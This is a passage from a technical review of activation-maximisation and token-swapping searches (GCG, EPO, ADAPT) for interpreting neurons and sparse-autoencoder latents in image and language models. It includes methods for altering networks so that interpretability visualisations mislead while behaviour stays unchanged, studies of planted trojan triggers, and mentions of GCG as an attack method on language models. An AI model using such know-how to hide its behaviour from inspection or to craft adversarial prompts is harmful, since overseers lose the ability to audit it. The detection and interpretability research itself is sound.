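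The neuron responds more weakly to Trump's associates, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Goh and colleagues compare it to a landscape of associations in which the person is "simply the tallest peak". The neuron's pre-activation varies even where the neuron is inactive, and pictures related to black and gay rights gave values around 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. In terms of the bell-shaped example, this neuron is selective at a high threshold but has a wide bump, whose slope a search can follow from far away.

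Gradient ascent produced recognisable pictures for many of these neurons, such as an infant in the Virgin Mary's arms for a Jesus neuron. Some of the pictures had extra guidance. Let g(x) be the activations in an earlier layer, and let f compute the neuron's activation from them. The team's "faceted" method maximises

f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The weights w come from a simple classifier trained to recognise a theme, such as faces. The second term rewards features that fit the theme and also raise the neuron. A face in the result is therefore partly the researchers' choice, but whose face it is depends on the neuron.

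Even with continuous input, the team found it hard to make feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models, and they could not explain why.

They also searched for text that matches an image neuron, using CLIP's text network and a hill-climbing algorithm. For a "happy" neuron, the results included "smile" and "happiness" along with a lot of gibberish. The team hand-picked the published examples, so these provide little evidence of how often the search works. But they show that a search over discrete text can sometimes identify a neuron's subject, at least when many different words match it.

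### Hidden units that look more selective than they are

Hidden units in classifiers resemble BERT's neurons more than output units do, but it is harder to show that they are selective. Gale and colleagues recorded the activations of AlexNet's hidden units on 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit looked like a detector for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, and it scored 0.92 on the selectivity measure that Morcos and colleagues had used. But the dataset contained 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so those 59 were less than 5 per cent of the total, and 72 of the monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all.

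Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also many other photographs. At the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, the team reports that over 99 per cent of the photographs above it were not monarchs. As with the neuron for paper titles, this is largely because the target is rare. Even if a unit responded to 90 per cent of monarchs and only 8 per cent of other photographs, 98 per cent of its responses would be false alarms. Still, a unit that responds to 8 per cent of photographs is far from highly selective.

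When volunteers judged optimised images for hidden units, they saw a common object only about 21 per cent of the time. Either the search failed or most of these units have no single preferred object. The recordings support the second explanation, since the team found no hidden unit that cleanly separated one class from the rest. Results on ordinary hidden units are therefore a weak test of whether gradient ascent can find what activates highly selective ones.

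### What a maximum reveals about a unit

Even a successful search can mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that the optimised images no longer matched the units' normal behaviour. They started with one unit F that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a classifier E to output 1 for natural images and 0 for images from a search. A new unit A combines them, with k a large constant:

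B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, which forces B to zero and leaves A equal to F. During a search, E is 0 and A equals D. So A responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. Applying this method to every output unit of the Inception-V1 network reduced accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Their second method needs no classifier. They added units to a ResNet-50 layer and set the units' biases so low that they stayed at zero on natural images. Optimised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, enough to switch the added units on. All 512 visualisations in the layer became nearly identical, while accuracy did not change. The added units would seem dead if tested only on photographs, yet gradient ascent activated them easily. The researchers had ensured this by having each added unit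 partly copy the weights of the original unit, so that it became active as the search increased the original unit's activation.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. At each layer, they compared the activations from images optimised for a class with the activations from photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, these activations were about as dissimilar as those from photographs of different classes, and they became more similar only in the last third. The optimised images activate the right output unit, but largely through different intermediate features from those photographs activate. The team tested only one network and one visualisation method, and recommends repeating the test for new methods.

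Their theoretical result assumes that the search has worked perfectly, so a researcher knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting the unit's other activations from this information can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. No method is even guaranteed to tell whether another input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

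Finding a unit's maximum doesn't show how selective the unit is. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, both x¹⁰⁰ and x^(1/100) have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but x¹⁰⁰ exceeds one half on only 0.7 per cent of inputs, while x^(1/100) does so on practically all of them. Showing how selective CLIP's person neurons are therefore required the separate checks on photographs.

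### Planted triggers in image classifiers

When researchers plant a trigger in a network, they know what the search should find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained twelve triggers into a ResNet50. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network classify an image as a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. The patches changed the network's answer in 92 to 98 per cent of tests, although the team had inserted each one into only one training image in 3,000.

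The team then used nine tools to construct images for the affected classes. A hundred people per tool tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Tools | How well people identified the triggers |
|---|---|
| TABOR (a trigger-reconstruction method); Fourier visualisation of the class unit; Fourier visualisation of inner units | No convincing success |
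| Adversarial patches; visualisation of inner units with a CPPN | In between |
| Visualisation of the class unit with a CPPN; two methods that optimise patches through an image generator; SNAFUE, which selects real photographs | Best on average, but each below 50% |

A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The CPPN and Fourier searches maximised the same class units in the same network, but the CPPN search was among the best tools and the Fourier search was among the worst. The units' selectivity can't explain the difference, since only the way of describing the image changed.

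No tool helped people find the style triggers. A low score doesn't always mean the search failed, because an image may activate the class unit strongly without looking like the trigger to a person. The search can also find the wrong peak, since the "bullfrog" unit responds to real bullfrogs as well as to the emoji. One team in a follow-up contest found that maximising a class unit tended to hide triggers behind stronger natural features.

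*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry beat the previous best score of 49 per cent. Between them, the two studies found methods that could reveal every patch and object trigger. The contest also included four secret object triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, and both compared the altered network with an ordinary one. The entry closest to standard activation maximisation found three. The methods still failed to reveal style triggers, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) attributes one entry's trouble with them to a design aimed mainly at patches.

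### Where images and text part ways

Digital images are discrete too, since each colour value is normally one of 256 levels, but rounding to the nearest level barely changes the input. For an image with values around the middle of the range, rounding moves the input vector by at most 0.4 per cent of its length. In the network that Poerner and colleagues studied, the average cosine of 0.24 means that replacing an embedding with that of a real word moved it by about 120 per cent of its length, assuming the two vectors were equally long. Discreteness causes problems when the allowed inputs are far apart compared with the distance over which the activation changes.

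Partial matches also raise activation more readily in images than in text. A patch of fur can raise a dog unit's activation before the image contains a whole dog, and the fur can appear almost anywhere because a convolutional network applies the same weights across the image. A token's ID has no parts that a search could find first. CLIP's Trump neuron is evidence that a selective neuron can have a usable gradient, but it doesn't show that BERT's neurons do.

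An optimised image also doesn't have to be an existing photograph, whereas a text search must end on tokens from a fixed list. SNAFUE comes close to imposing the same requirement on images. It optimises synthetic patches, then searches 265,457 real image patches for those with the most similar internal activations. It tests 300 of these on the network and keeps the best ten, much as a text search might map its result to a shortlist of real tokens.

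Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to make a ResNet-18 mistake clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines. The synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the images, but only one of the 1,000 real patches that SNAFUE selected did so. The drop resembles the one from optimised embeddings to real words in BERT, although the synthetic patches had continuous pixels. The comparison is imperfect because SNAFUE excludes patches that the network already associates with the target class, and because the team didn't test every real patch. The collection may have contained a better patch, or it may have contained nothing that worked.

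## Benchmarks of search by swapping tokens

An optimised embedding or image patch usually produces less activation once it is converted to a real word or photograph. A search that moves only between real tokens avoids this loss. Researchers have run such searches on hundreds of latents and other directions in language models, so the evidence is much broader than the few published runs on BERT.

### How a token-swapping search works

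The basic version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for attacks on language models. To use it on a neuron, a researcher fills a prompt of fixed length with random tokens and repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt, then use one backward pass to compute the token gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
2. Shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates at each position.
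3. Make a batch of new prompts, each with one swap drawn at random from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on all the new prompts and keep the one with the highest activation.

Suppose the current prompt in GPT-2 is "the red cat sat", with an activation of 0.2. The backward pass gives about 201,000 estimates, one for each token at each of the four positions. A shortlist of 512 tokens for each position leaves 2,048 possible swaps, and the search tests perhaps 32 of them. If "the red school sat" has an activation of 3.1 and no other tested prompt has a higher one, it becomes the current prompt, and the next backward pass starts from there.

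The random draw in step 3 can make a search miss a token that the gradient has shortlisted correctly. For GCG, Cardoso and colleagues list prompts of 10 tokens, shortlists of 512 tokens, 32 new prompts per iteration and 50 iterations. They measure a latent's activation only at the last position. If the latent responds to a single token, each new prompt has a 1 in 5,120 chance of putting that token in the last position. A run tests 1,600 prompts, so it finds the token only about 27 per cent of the time, even if the token is on the shortlist throughout.

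If the researcher instead counts the highest activation anywhere in the prompt, the token can appear at any of the ten positions, and the chance rises to about 96 per cent. Shorter lists also help, provided they still include the token. So when a search fails on a detector of one token, the cause may be bad luck in sampling rather than a bad gradient.

### EPO's preference for plausible text

GCG usually returns gibberish. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method that Thompson and colleagues built on GCG, subtracts a penalty for improbable text from the activation f(t) of a prompt t:

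L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ × CE(t)

CE(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. Twelve-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as plausible text.

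The weight λ sets how much activation the search trades for fluency. A prompt's score is its activation minus λ times its cross-entropy. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 8, and another has 6 and 4. The first scores higher when λ is 0.1 (7.2 to 5.6), but the second scores higher when λ is 1 (2 to 0). The best weight varies from neuron to neuron, so EPO runs with several at once.

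In the Pythia experiments, EPO kept a population of eight prompts, one for each of eight weights (λ) between 0.1 and 10. It used GCG's method to generate 32 variants of each prompt, then kept the variant that scored highest under each weight from all 256. The same variant could be kept for several weights, and forbidding this made the results substantially worse. The final population ranges from fluent prompts with modest activations to gibberish with high ones. GCG is the special case with one prompt and a λ of zero.

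EPO and GCG often get stuck, so EPO restarts every 30 iterations. It draws a weight at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best with that weight, and discards the rest. The population is worse right after a restart, but within ten iterations it is typically better than before at every level of fluency. A run of 300 iterations tested 76,800 prompts and took about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

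The penalty does not guarantee readable text. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) used EPO to find prompts that move a model's activations away from directions associated with traits such as sycophancy. Even with a population of 100 and 1,000 iterations, the most effective prompts were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent. Starting from a short relevant phrase instead of random tokens made the prompts more fluent with little loss of effect.

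### The "example" neuron in Pythia

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO most thoroughly on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. They ran it 60 times from random 12-token prompts and compared the resulting prompts with the 64 most activating passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile. The results varied widely between runs.

Activations above 5 came almost entirely from phrases related to examples. The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations of these phrases activate it more strongly. A prompt ending in "for EX'd example" reached 8.85, and the highest activation in the published examples is 10.16. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to normal for the Pile, EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the corpus passages did.

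Thompson and colleagues present "exmaple" as a rare trigger that a corpus search would need a lot of text to find. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish how rare the misspelling is, because it could appear many times in 500 million tokens and still not make a list of 64 passages if correctly spelled phrases activate the neuron more. Combinations like "ie for example" and "example f.ie." are stronger evidence that EPO can find inputs outside a corpus, since hardly anyone would write them.

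This neuron is also a favourable target because a search can improve in small steps from many starting points. Many spellings and phrases activate it, combining several activates it more strongly, and many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5. Success on this neuron is evidence that token-swapping works on neurons in a large language model, but a neuron that detects a single token would be a much harder test.

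A quick trial on six other neurons, with one run each, shows how much the highest activation can drop when only fluent prompts are counted. For neuron 1 in layer 7, the best prompt with a perplexity under 100 (a cross-entropy under 4.6) had an activation of only 0.22, compared with 3.41 for the best prompt without that limit. For neuron 2 in layer 12, the activations were 4.95 and 6.78. A researcher who looked only at fluent prompts might conclude that the first neuron has no strong trigger.

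The broadest test in the Pythia study used random directions instead of neurons. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 directions at each of seven layers and looked for prompts that moved the model's running vector as far as possible along each one. They compared EPO with 1,024 random prompts and with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile.

EPO reached the highest values when any prompt was allowed, but the corpus search was slightly ahead when only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 counted. Both did far better than random prompts. Thompson and colleagues illustrate this difference with a value 7.5 standard deviations above the random average, which one random prompt in about 30 trillion would reach if the values followed a normal curve.

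Random directions are nearly the opposite of highly selective neurons, because almost any change of token moves the vector slightly along a random direction, so the search always has a slope to follow. These results make it unlikely that the discreteness of text stops gradient-guided search from working in general, but they don't show what happens when most swaps have no effect.

### SAE latents in ContextBench

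SAE latents are more varied targets, ranging from single punctuation marks to whole languages. Applying EPO to them in 2024 produced moderately interpretable prompts, according to Cardoso and colleagues. Larger comparisons followed, and Graham and colleagues presented their benchmark, ContextBench, at ICLR in 2026.

Graham and colleagues chose 205 latents by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and sorted them by density, vocabulary diversity and locality. Density is how often a latent is active in ordinary text. Vocabulary diversity is the range of words that activate it. Locality is whether its activation is concentrated on single tokens (local) or spread over a passage (global). For example, a latent for the word "off" is local and has low diversity, while a latent for German text is global and has high diversity.

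The published results for activation cover the 102 Gemma latents. Graham and colleagues ran EPO three times on each latent, with eight prompts of 36 tokens and 150 iterations. They counted only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they based on human writing, and measured the highest activation on any token. EPO's best prompt beat the best corpus passage on 95.1 per cent of latents and beat GPT-4o on 97.3 per cent, although GPT-4o was given a description of each latent and its top corpus passages.

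In one case, GPT-4o followed a misleading published description of a latent, but EPO's gradient-guided search found that this nearly single-token latent mostly responds to the number "1". However, "1" is a common token and could appear at any of 36 positions.

Two extensions of EPO did somewhat better than the original. One periodically uses GPT-4o to generate variations on the current prompts, and it beat plain EPO on 57 per cent of latents. The other freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation and uses a second language model to rewrite the rest, and it beat plain EPO on 60 per cent. Both can change several tokens at once, whereas GCG swaps one at a time.

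The corpus was a weak baseline for rare latents. Neuronpedia, the online catalogue that supplied the corpus passages, lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens for one of the Gemma SAEs. That is about 4.7 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the text in the Pythia comparison. If Neuronpedia used the same amount of text for the latents in ContextBench, the rarest of them, at a density of 0.001 per cent, would have been active on only about 47 tokens, and the highest of those activations may be well below what ordinary text can produce.

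Graham and colleagues also excluded latents rarer than that, since some might never be active. Their sample therefore has no latents like the very rare neurons that look dead in a corpus, but it does include detectors of common words, which can be just as selective.

### Why a single-word latent can have a low ratio

Vocabulary diversity made the largest difference to the activation ratio. The table gives the average ratio for local latents, using the best-performing method for each group, with the number of latents in brackets.

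| Density | Low diversity | Medium diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.71 (8) | 2.49 (3) | 5.17 (2) |
| Medium | 1.87 (11) | 6.12 (6) | 14.04 (2) |
| High | 2.14 (9) | 2.92 (4) | 2.32 (2) |

The latents most like token detectors are in the low-diversity column, and they have the lowest ratio in every row, as Bäuerle and Wexler's idea of over-specialised neurons would predict. But the same pattern would also appear if every search had succeeded perfectly, because the ratio depends on how far a latent's activation can rise above its corpus maximum.

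One hypothetical latent responds to "off", with an activation between 8 and 11 depending on the surrounding words. "Off" is common, so a corpus will contain it in thousands of contexts, and one of them might reach 10.5. A second hypothetical latent gains 2 units for each word about cooking. Real sentences contain at most four such words, which gives an activation of 8, but a constructed prompt can contain twelve, which gives 24.

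| Latent | Corpus maximum | True maximum | Ratio of a perfect search | Ratio of a search that reaches half the true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "off" | 10.5 | 11 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| Cooking words | 8 | 24 | 3 | 1.5 |

A poor search on the cooking latent has a higher ratio than a perfect search on "off", so a low ratio can mean either that the search failed or that the latent had little room for improvement. If the ratio is well below 1, however, the corpus contains an input that the search missed.

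A real latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 shows why there may be little room for improvement. Neuronpedia describes it as responding to dreams and aspirations, and the words it most promotes in the model's output are forms of "dream". It is active on 0.044 per cent of tokens, or about 2,000 times in 4.7 million. If most of those tokens are forms of "dream", the corpus already contains the word in a wide range of contexts.

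The averages in ContextBench also need caution. The high-diversity groups contain only two to six latents each, so one extreme value can dominate an average. Some corpus passages have a ratio as high as 35, although none should exceed 1 if the divisor is really the corpus maximum. A few ratios are negative, which suggests that Graham and colleagues measured latents before the nonlinearity while the divisor came from a different calculation. The win percentages are more reliable because both methods in a comparison have the same divisor on each latent.

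### ADAPT and three older searches

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT specifically for SAE latents. It starts with a beam search, which uses no gradients. The search begins with 5,000 single tokens, then repeatedly extends each prompt with tokens the model predicts are likely to come next and keeps the prompts with the highest activations. It also inserts tokens in the middle of prompts. If it only added tokens at the end, a latent for the word "foo" would lead to "foo foo foo", when a better context before a single "foo" might raise the activation more.

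The second stage lasts 25 iterations. On average, half use GCG's gradient-guided swaps, and the others replace tokens with ones to which the model assigns high probability in that position. ADAPT keeps three groups of prompts and reserves places for the best in each, so variations on one early success can't fill the whole population. A fluency penalty starts low and increases during the run.

ADAPT's broad start could matter a great deal for a token detector. GCG with six random prompts starts with six tokens in the last position, out of about 256,000 in Gemma 2's vocabulary. ADAPT starts with 5,000, about 2 per cent of the vocabulary if they are all different. It can then reach many more by following likely continuations, even if the latent has no useful gradient.

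The benchmark covers 486 latents in Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers between layers 3 and 25. Cardoso and colleagues spread the sample across 27 combinations of density, locality and vocabulary diversity. They compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST. BEAST is a beam search that only adds tokens at the end. For each pair of methods, the table gives the share of latents on which the more successful method reached the higher activation.

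| More successful method | Other method | Share of latents won |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

ADAPT had the highest average activation ratio, or tied for it, in all six layers. Among the older methods, GCG had the best average in the early layers and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. The OPT survey found that early layers contain more neurons that depend on the current token alone. If the same is true of latents, GCG did relatively well where narrow tuning should have caused it the most trouble. But the token gradient should also be more accurate in early layers, because there is less processing between the embedding and the latent, so the two effects are hard to separate.

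Prompts that produced high activations usually had recognisable content. Three raters scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious match with the corpus passages). For GCG, the correlation between rating and activation was 0.645, and prompts that activated a latent more strongly than the corpus passages did were overwhelmingly interpretable, even though the search did not favour fluent text. ADAPT's prompts had significantly higher ratings than GCG's. One rater was an author, and the authors wrote the explanations the raters used, but the raters saw the prompts in random order.

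### Why EPO wins one comparison and loses the other

EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent of the latents in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2 per cent in ADAPT's benchmark. Both teams used latents from the same family of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but they ran the two methods under very different conditions.

| | ContextBench | ADAPT's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Three runs, one prompt each | Six independent prompts |
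| EPO | Three runs, eight linked prompts each | Six linked prompts |
| Iterations | 150 | 50 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Outputs counted | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | All |

The number of prompts could account for most of the reversal. If the final activations of all prompts were independent draws from the same distribution, the best of m prompts would beat the best of n with probability m / (m + n). In ContextBench, EPO had 24 prompts and GCG had 3, so EPO would win 89 per cent of the time without being a better method.

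EPO's prompts are not independent, however. Cardoso and colleagues attribute its poor result to its shared selection, which quickly fills the population with minor variations of one prompt. GCG would win 6/7 of the comparisons, or 86 per cent, if EPO's six linked prompts were equivalent to one independent prompt, and half if they were equivalent to six. The actual 63.2 per cent corresponds to about three and a half. The calculation is crude, since EPO's version in this benchmark could also insert and delete tokens, but it shows that neither result requires a large difference in quality between the two searches.

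The fluency filter helped EPO too. Only 124 of GCG's 306 outputs in ContextBench had a cross-entropy in the permitted range, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. GCG had no acceptable output for 22 of the 102 latents, and the filter may have excluded many of GCG's strongest prompts. But the filter can't fully explain EPO's lead, because without it EPO's outputs still had an average ratio of 3.33, compared with 2.18 for GCG.

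A second test in ContextBench also suggests that the number of attempts matters. When the target was the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the highest activation, GCG beat EPO on 68.4 per cent of latents, even with the filter. GCG contributed 2,391 outputs and EPO 1,196. The change of target may also have mattered, because every token can add to an average, so even a simple search frequently finds small improvements.

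The fluency penalty seems to make it harder to find inputs that activate a latent strongly, at least for GCG. Cardoso and colleagues tested GCG with this penalty on 50 latents, most of them difficult, using weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights reduced activations across the whole set, and a weight of 1 didn't make the prompts noticeably easier to interpret. EPO's advantage in ContextBench therefore probably came from its larger population and restarts rather than its preference for fluent text.

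### How much the gradients contributed

For 70.4 per cent of the latents, ADAPT found a more strongly activating input than GCG did in about the same time. Many of GCG's poor results were therefore failures of its search, not limits of the latents. This doesn't show that gradients could have led to the stronger inputs, because ADAPT's beam search and half of its later swaps don't use gradients.

BEAST gives a cleaner comparison because it uses no gradients and guides its search only by likely text and measured activations. Its settings allowed it to test about 41,000 prompts per latent, at least four times as many as GCG, yet GCG did better on 56.4 per cent of latents and BEAST on the other 43.6 per cent. Gradients therefore made the search considerably more efficient on average.

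If narrow tuning is why gradient-based search fails on those latents, most of them should respond to a single token. ADAPT's benchmark includes the measurements needed to check this. For each of a latent's top corpus passages, Cardoso and colleagues divide the highest activation by the sum of all the activations, then average the results to get a locality score. A passage with activations of 8, 1 and 1 scores 0.8. Their diversity score is the number of different tokens that have the highest activation in a passage, ignoring capitalization, divided by the number of passages. If "syn" or "Syn" has the highest activation in each of 15 passages, the score is 1/15.

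Cardoso and colleagues describe the search for a local, rarely active latent as a "needle-in-a-haystack" task, since only one token may activate it. But they used these scores to choose a varied sample and did not report how often each method succeeded at different levels of selectivity. In the results by layer, BEAST overtakes GCG only near the end of the network, which depth could explain at least as well as narrow tuning.

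## Measurements of gradient accuracy and of searches getting stuck

A token-swapping search can miss a strongly activating input because the gradient ranks a useful token too low for the search to test it. It can also get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, however accurate the ranking is. Cardoso and colleagues ran a separate experiment on each problem, using latents from their benchmark.

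### A measure of difficulty

To choose latents for the experiments, the team needed to know which ones were hard for GCG. It averaged the activations of all six GCG prompts over the whole run, counting negative values as zero, and compared the result with the highest activation in the corpus, a_max:

H = a_max / (average activation over all prompts and iterations)

If a_max is 10 and all six prompts reach 10 almost immediately, the hardness H is about 1. If the activations average 5, H is 2. Slow searches also raise H. Six prompts that stay at 0 for 40 iterations and then jump to 10 have an average of 2, so H is 5 even though every search succeeded. Because H is measured relative to the corpus maximum, a latent whose activation can rise far above that maximum looks easy even if the search is poor.

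H measures how GCG performed on a latent, so a high value is not evidence that the latent responds to only a narrow range of inputs. The team used H to pick two sets of 50 latents. The balanced set has 10 latents from each fifth of the difficulty range and covers all six layers of the benchmark. The hard set comes from the last three of those layers, with 5 latents from the easiest fifth and 15 from the hardest.

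### How well the gradient ranks swaps

For each latent in the balanced set, Cardoso and colleagues took the most and least successful of GCG's six prompts and replayed the search. They generated 128 new swaps for the prompts along the way. For 64 of these, they drew tokens at random from the gradient's top 1,024, and for the other 64, they sampled tokens that were likely in that position according to the language model. The new swaps did not change the path of the search, so both methods were applied to the same prompts. They then looked up the gradient's rank for every swap that raised the activation.

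Improvements were spread almost evenly across the gradient's 1,024 ranked choices, so a token near rank 1,000 was nearly as likely to help as one near rank 1. But the top ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain because their improvements were larger on average. For example, suppose there are 100 improvements, 25 in each quarter of the ranking. If they average 2 units in the first quarter and 0.5 in the others, the first quarter has 25 per cent of the improvements but 57 per cent of the gain.

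The gradient is a noisy but informative signal, despite the even spread. The 1,024 tokens are only 0.4 per cent of Gemma 2's vocabulary, so the gradient could separate them from the rest very well and still order them badly. The team checked this with a third sample, drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and found more improvements among tokens that the gradient ranked higher. A search can therefore use the gradient to narrow the choice of tokens, but it needs forward passes to choose among those that remain.

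The swaps that the language model proposed had a different pattern. Many of the improvements were at the top of the gradient's ranking, but another group, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues some useful tokens.

The size of this bias is uncertain because the counts include only the swaps that helped, not all the swaps tested at each rank. Language models often propose commas and line breaks. If the gradient ranks those tokens last, the bottom of the ranking will contain many tested swaps, and so many improvements, even if each swap seldom helps. The uniform sample doesn't have this problem because it tests about the same number of tokens at every rank. Still, some punctuation marks at the bottom of the ranking did raise the activation, and a shortlist of 512 tokens would never include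 them.

Leaving out one punctuation mark could greatly weaken a prompt's effect. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to construct prompts that have the same effect on a model's output as an ordinary sentence. They then removed one token at a time and measured how much the output changed. In models not further trained as chat assistants, the most influential token was a punctuation mark more often than any other part of speech. In one prompt, removing the final exclamation mark changed the output by 14.04 on their scale, compared with 2.55 for the next most influential token.

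GCG evidently found these marks, so the bias doesn't exclude punctuation entirely. Melamed and colleagues also searched for prompts that produce a particular output, rather than prompts that activate a latent. They attribute part of the effect to position, because the last token of a prompt strongly influences what comes next.

### Accuracy at longer distances

In the text-retrieval models that Su and colleagues studied, the gradient seldom ranked the best swap first, but it ranked that swap in the top ten 58 per cent of the time. A random ranking of 32,500 tokens, the vocabulary size in their example, would do so about once in 3,000 attempts. Their target was the similarity between a passage and a set of search queries. This was easier than a typical latent because almost any swap changes the similarity slightly, whereas many latents are inactive on most inputs.

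Other researchers found the estimates much less reliable for distant tokens. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, designed a method that samples text from a language model by repeatedly replacing single words. It uses the token gradient to propose a swap, then computes the swap's true effect and uses it to accept or reject the swap. They report that the method would reject nearly every proposal if it could choose from the whole vocabulary, because the errors are extremely large for distant tokens. They therefore added a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new embeddings.

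Errors in the estimated gains affect such a sampler more than they affect a search. The sampler proposes each swap in proportion to the exponential of its estimated gain, so overestimating a gain by 10 makes it propose that swap about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as often. A search that shortlists 512 tokens can succeed even if only one of them is good.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also restricted its search to nearby tokens. It looks for glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model often can't repeat when asked, typically because they were too rare in its training data. To find them, it searches for tokens that make the model very uncertain about what to write. It considers the 32 untested tokens closest to the current one, uses the gradient to pick eight, and tests those. It generally found fewer glitch tokens as the neighbourhood grew, and far fewer with no limit on distance.

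GlitchMiner attributes this decline to the gradient becoming less accurate, but it may have another cause. Glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space, which an earlier detection method exploited. A search that stayed close to one glitch token would probably find others even if its gradient were useless. Restricting the search to nearby tokens also doesn't suit every neuron. In Bäuerle and Wexler's "for" example, the closest tokens barely activated the neuron, so a local search might have no signal to follow.

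### One right token in a whole vocabulary

Gradients can still lead to a single right token among tens of thousands. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm to recover a text from stored activations. Only one token matches at each position, and the algorithm uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try first. On Llama 3.1 8B, it tried an average of 0.21 per cent of the vocabulary, or about 270 of 128,255 tokens, before it found the match. Random order would take about 64,000 tries. On GPT-2, using gradients reduced the average time for a 20-token prompt from 3,890 seconds to 28.

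Gradient-based search can therefore succeed even when there is only one right answer. But matching a whole vector gives the search far more guidance than a single neuron's activation, which may be the same for nearly every wrong token.

Even in this favourable task, the gradient often leads close to the right token without singling it out. Słowikowski and Majewski tracked how many tokens were closer to the optimised embedding than the right one. In one test, they recovered 443 tokens correctly, and for these the right token was typically the closest or nearly the closest before step 300. For the 26 they got wrong, it typically never became the closest in 2,000 steps.

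In a larger sample, the right token was rarely far down the list, even when the method chose the wrong one, so testing more candidates often fixed the error. Doubling the number of steps to 2,000 without changing the number of candidates also raised the share of prompts recovered exactly, to about 84 per cent. This increase was a little over half of the gain from increasing both steps and candidates, although the samples of prompts differed in size.

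### Averaging several gradients

Restricting a search to nearby tokens is one response to inaccurate gradients. Another is to measure the slope in more than one place. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, put k random tokens, v₁ to v_k, into the position they want to change, one after another. They compute the gradient at each and rank every token v by its score against the average:

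score(v) = e_v · (1/k) Σ_j ∇f(e_{v_j})

They expected this to reduce noise and to describe the function more accurately far from the current token. To test it, they searched for short prompts that make GPT-2 (762 million parameters) or GPT-J (6 billion parameters) write a specified output.

For three-token outputs from GPT-2, the averaged gradient succeeded in 58 per cent of runs. AutoPrompt, an older method that uses only the gradient at the current token, succeeded in 29 per cent, and a search with Gumbel-softmax in 4 per cent. These figures exclude outputs that no method produced, since the model may be unable to produce them. Jones and colleagues attribute the improvement over AutoPrompt to averaging, because the other new part of their method has no effect when the output is fixed.

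The advantage was smaller but consistent when the targets were the names of the 100 US senators.

| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | Success with averaged gradients | Success with a single gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | Lower-case only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lower-case only | 41% | 26% |

The Gumbel-softmax search never succeeded in more than 5 per cent of runs on this task. This is much broader evidence against softened inputs than the few runs on BERT, and the targets were not neurons. The result suggests that Bäuerle and Wexler's search method could have caused many of their failures, regardless of what the neurons responded to.

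Averaging leaves the score linear in the embedding, so the token furthest in one direction still scores highest, even if the peak is closer. Averaging also can't help when all the gradients are zero. If a neuron's gradient is zero at 99 per cent of tokens, one random token has a 1 per cent chance of giving an informative gradient, and 32 random tokens have a 28 per cent chance of giving at least one.

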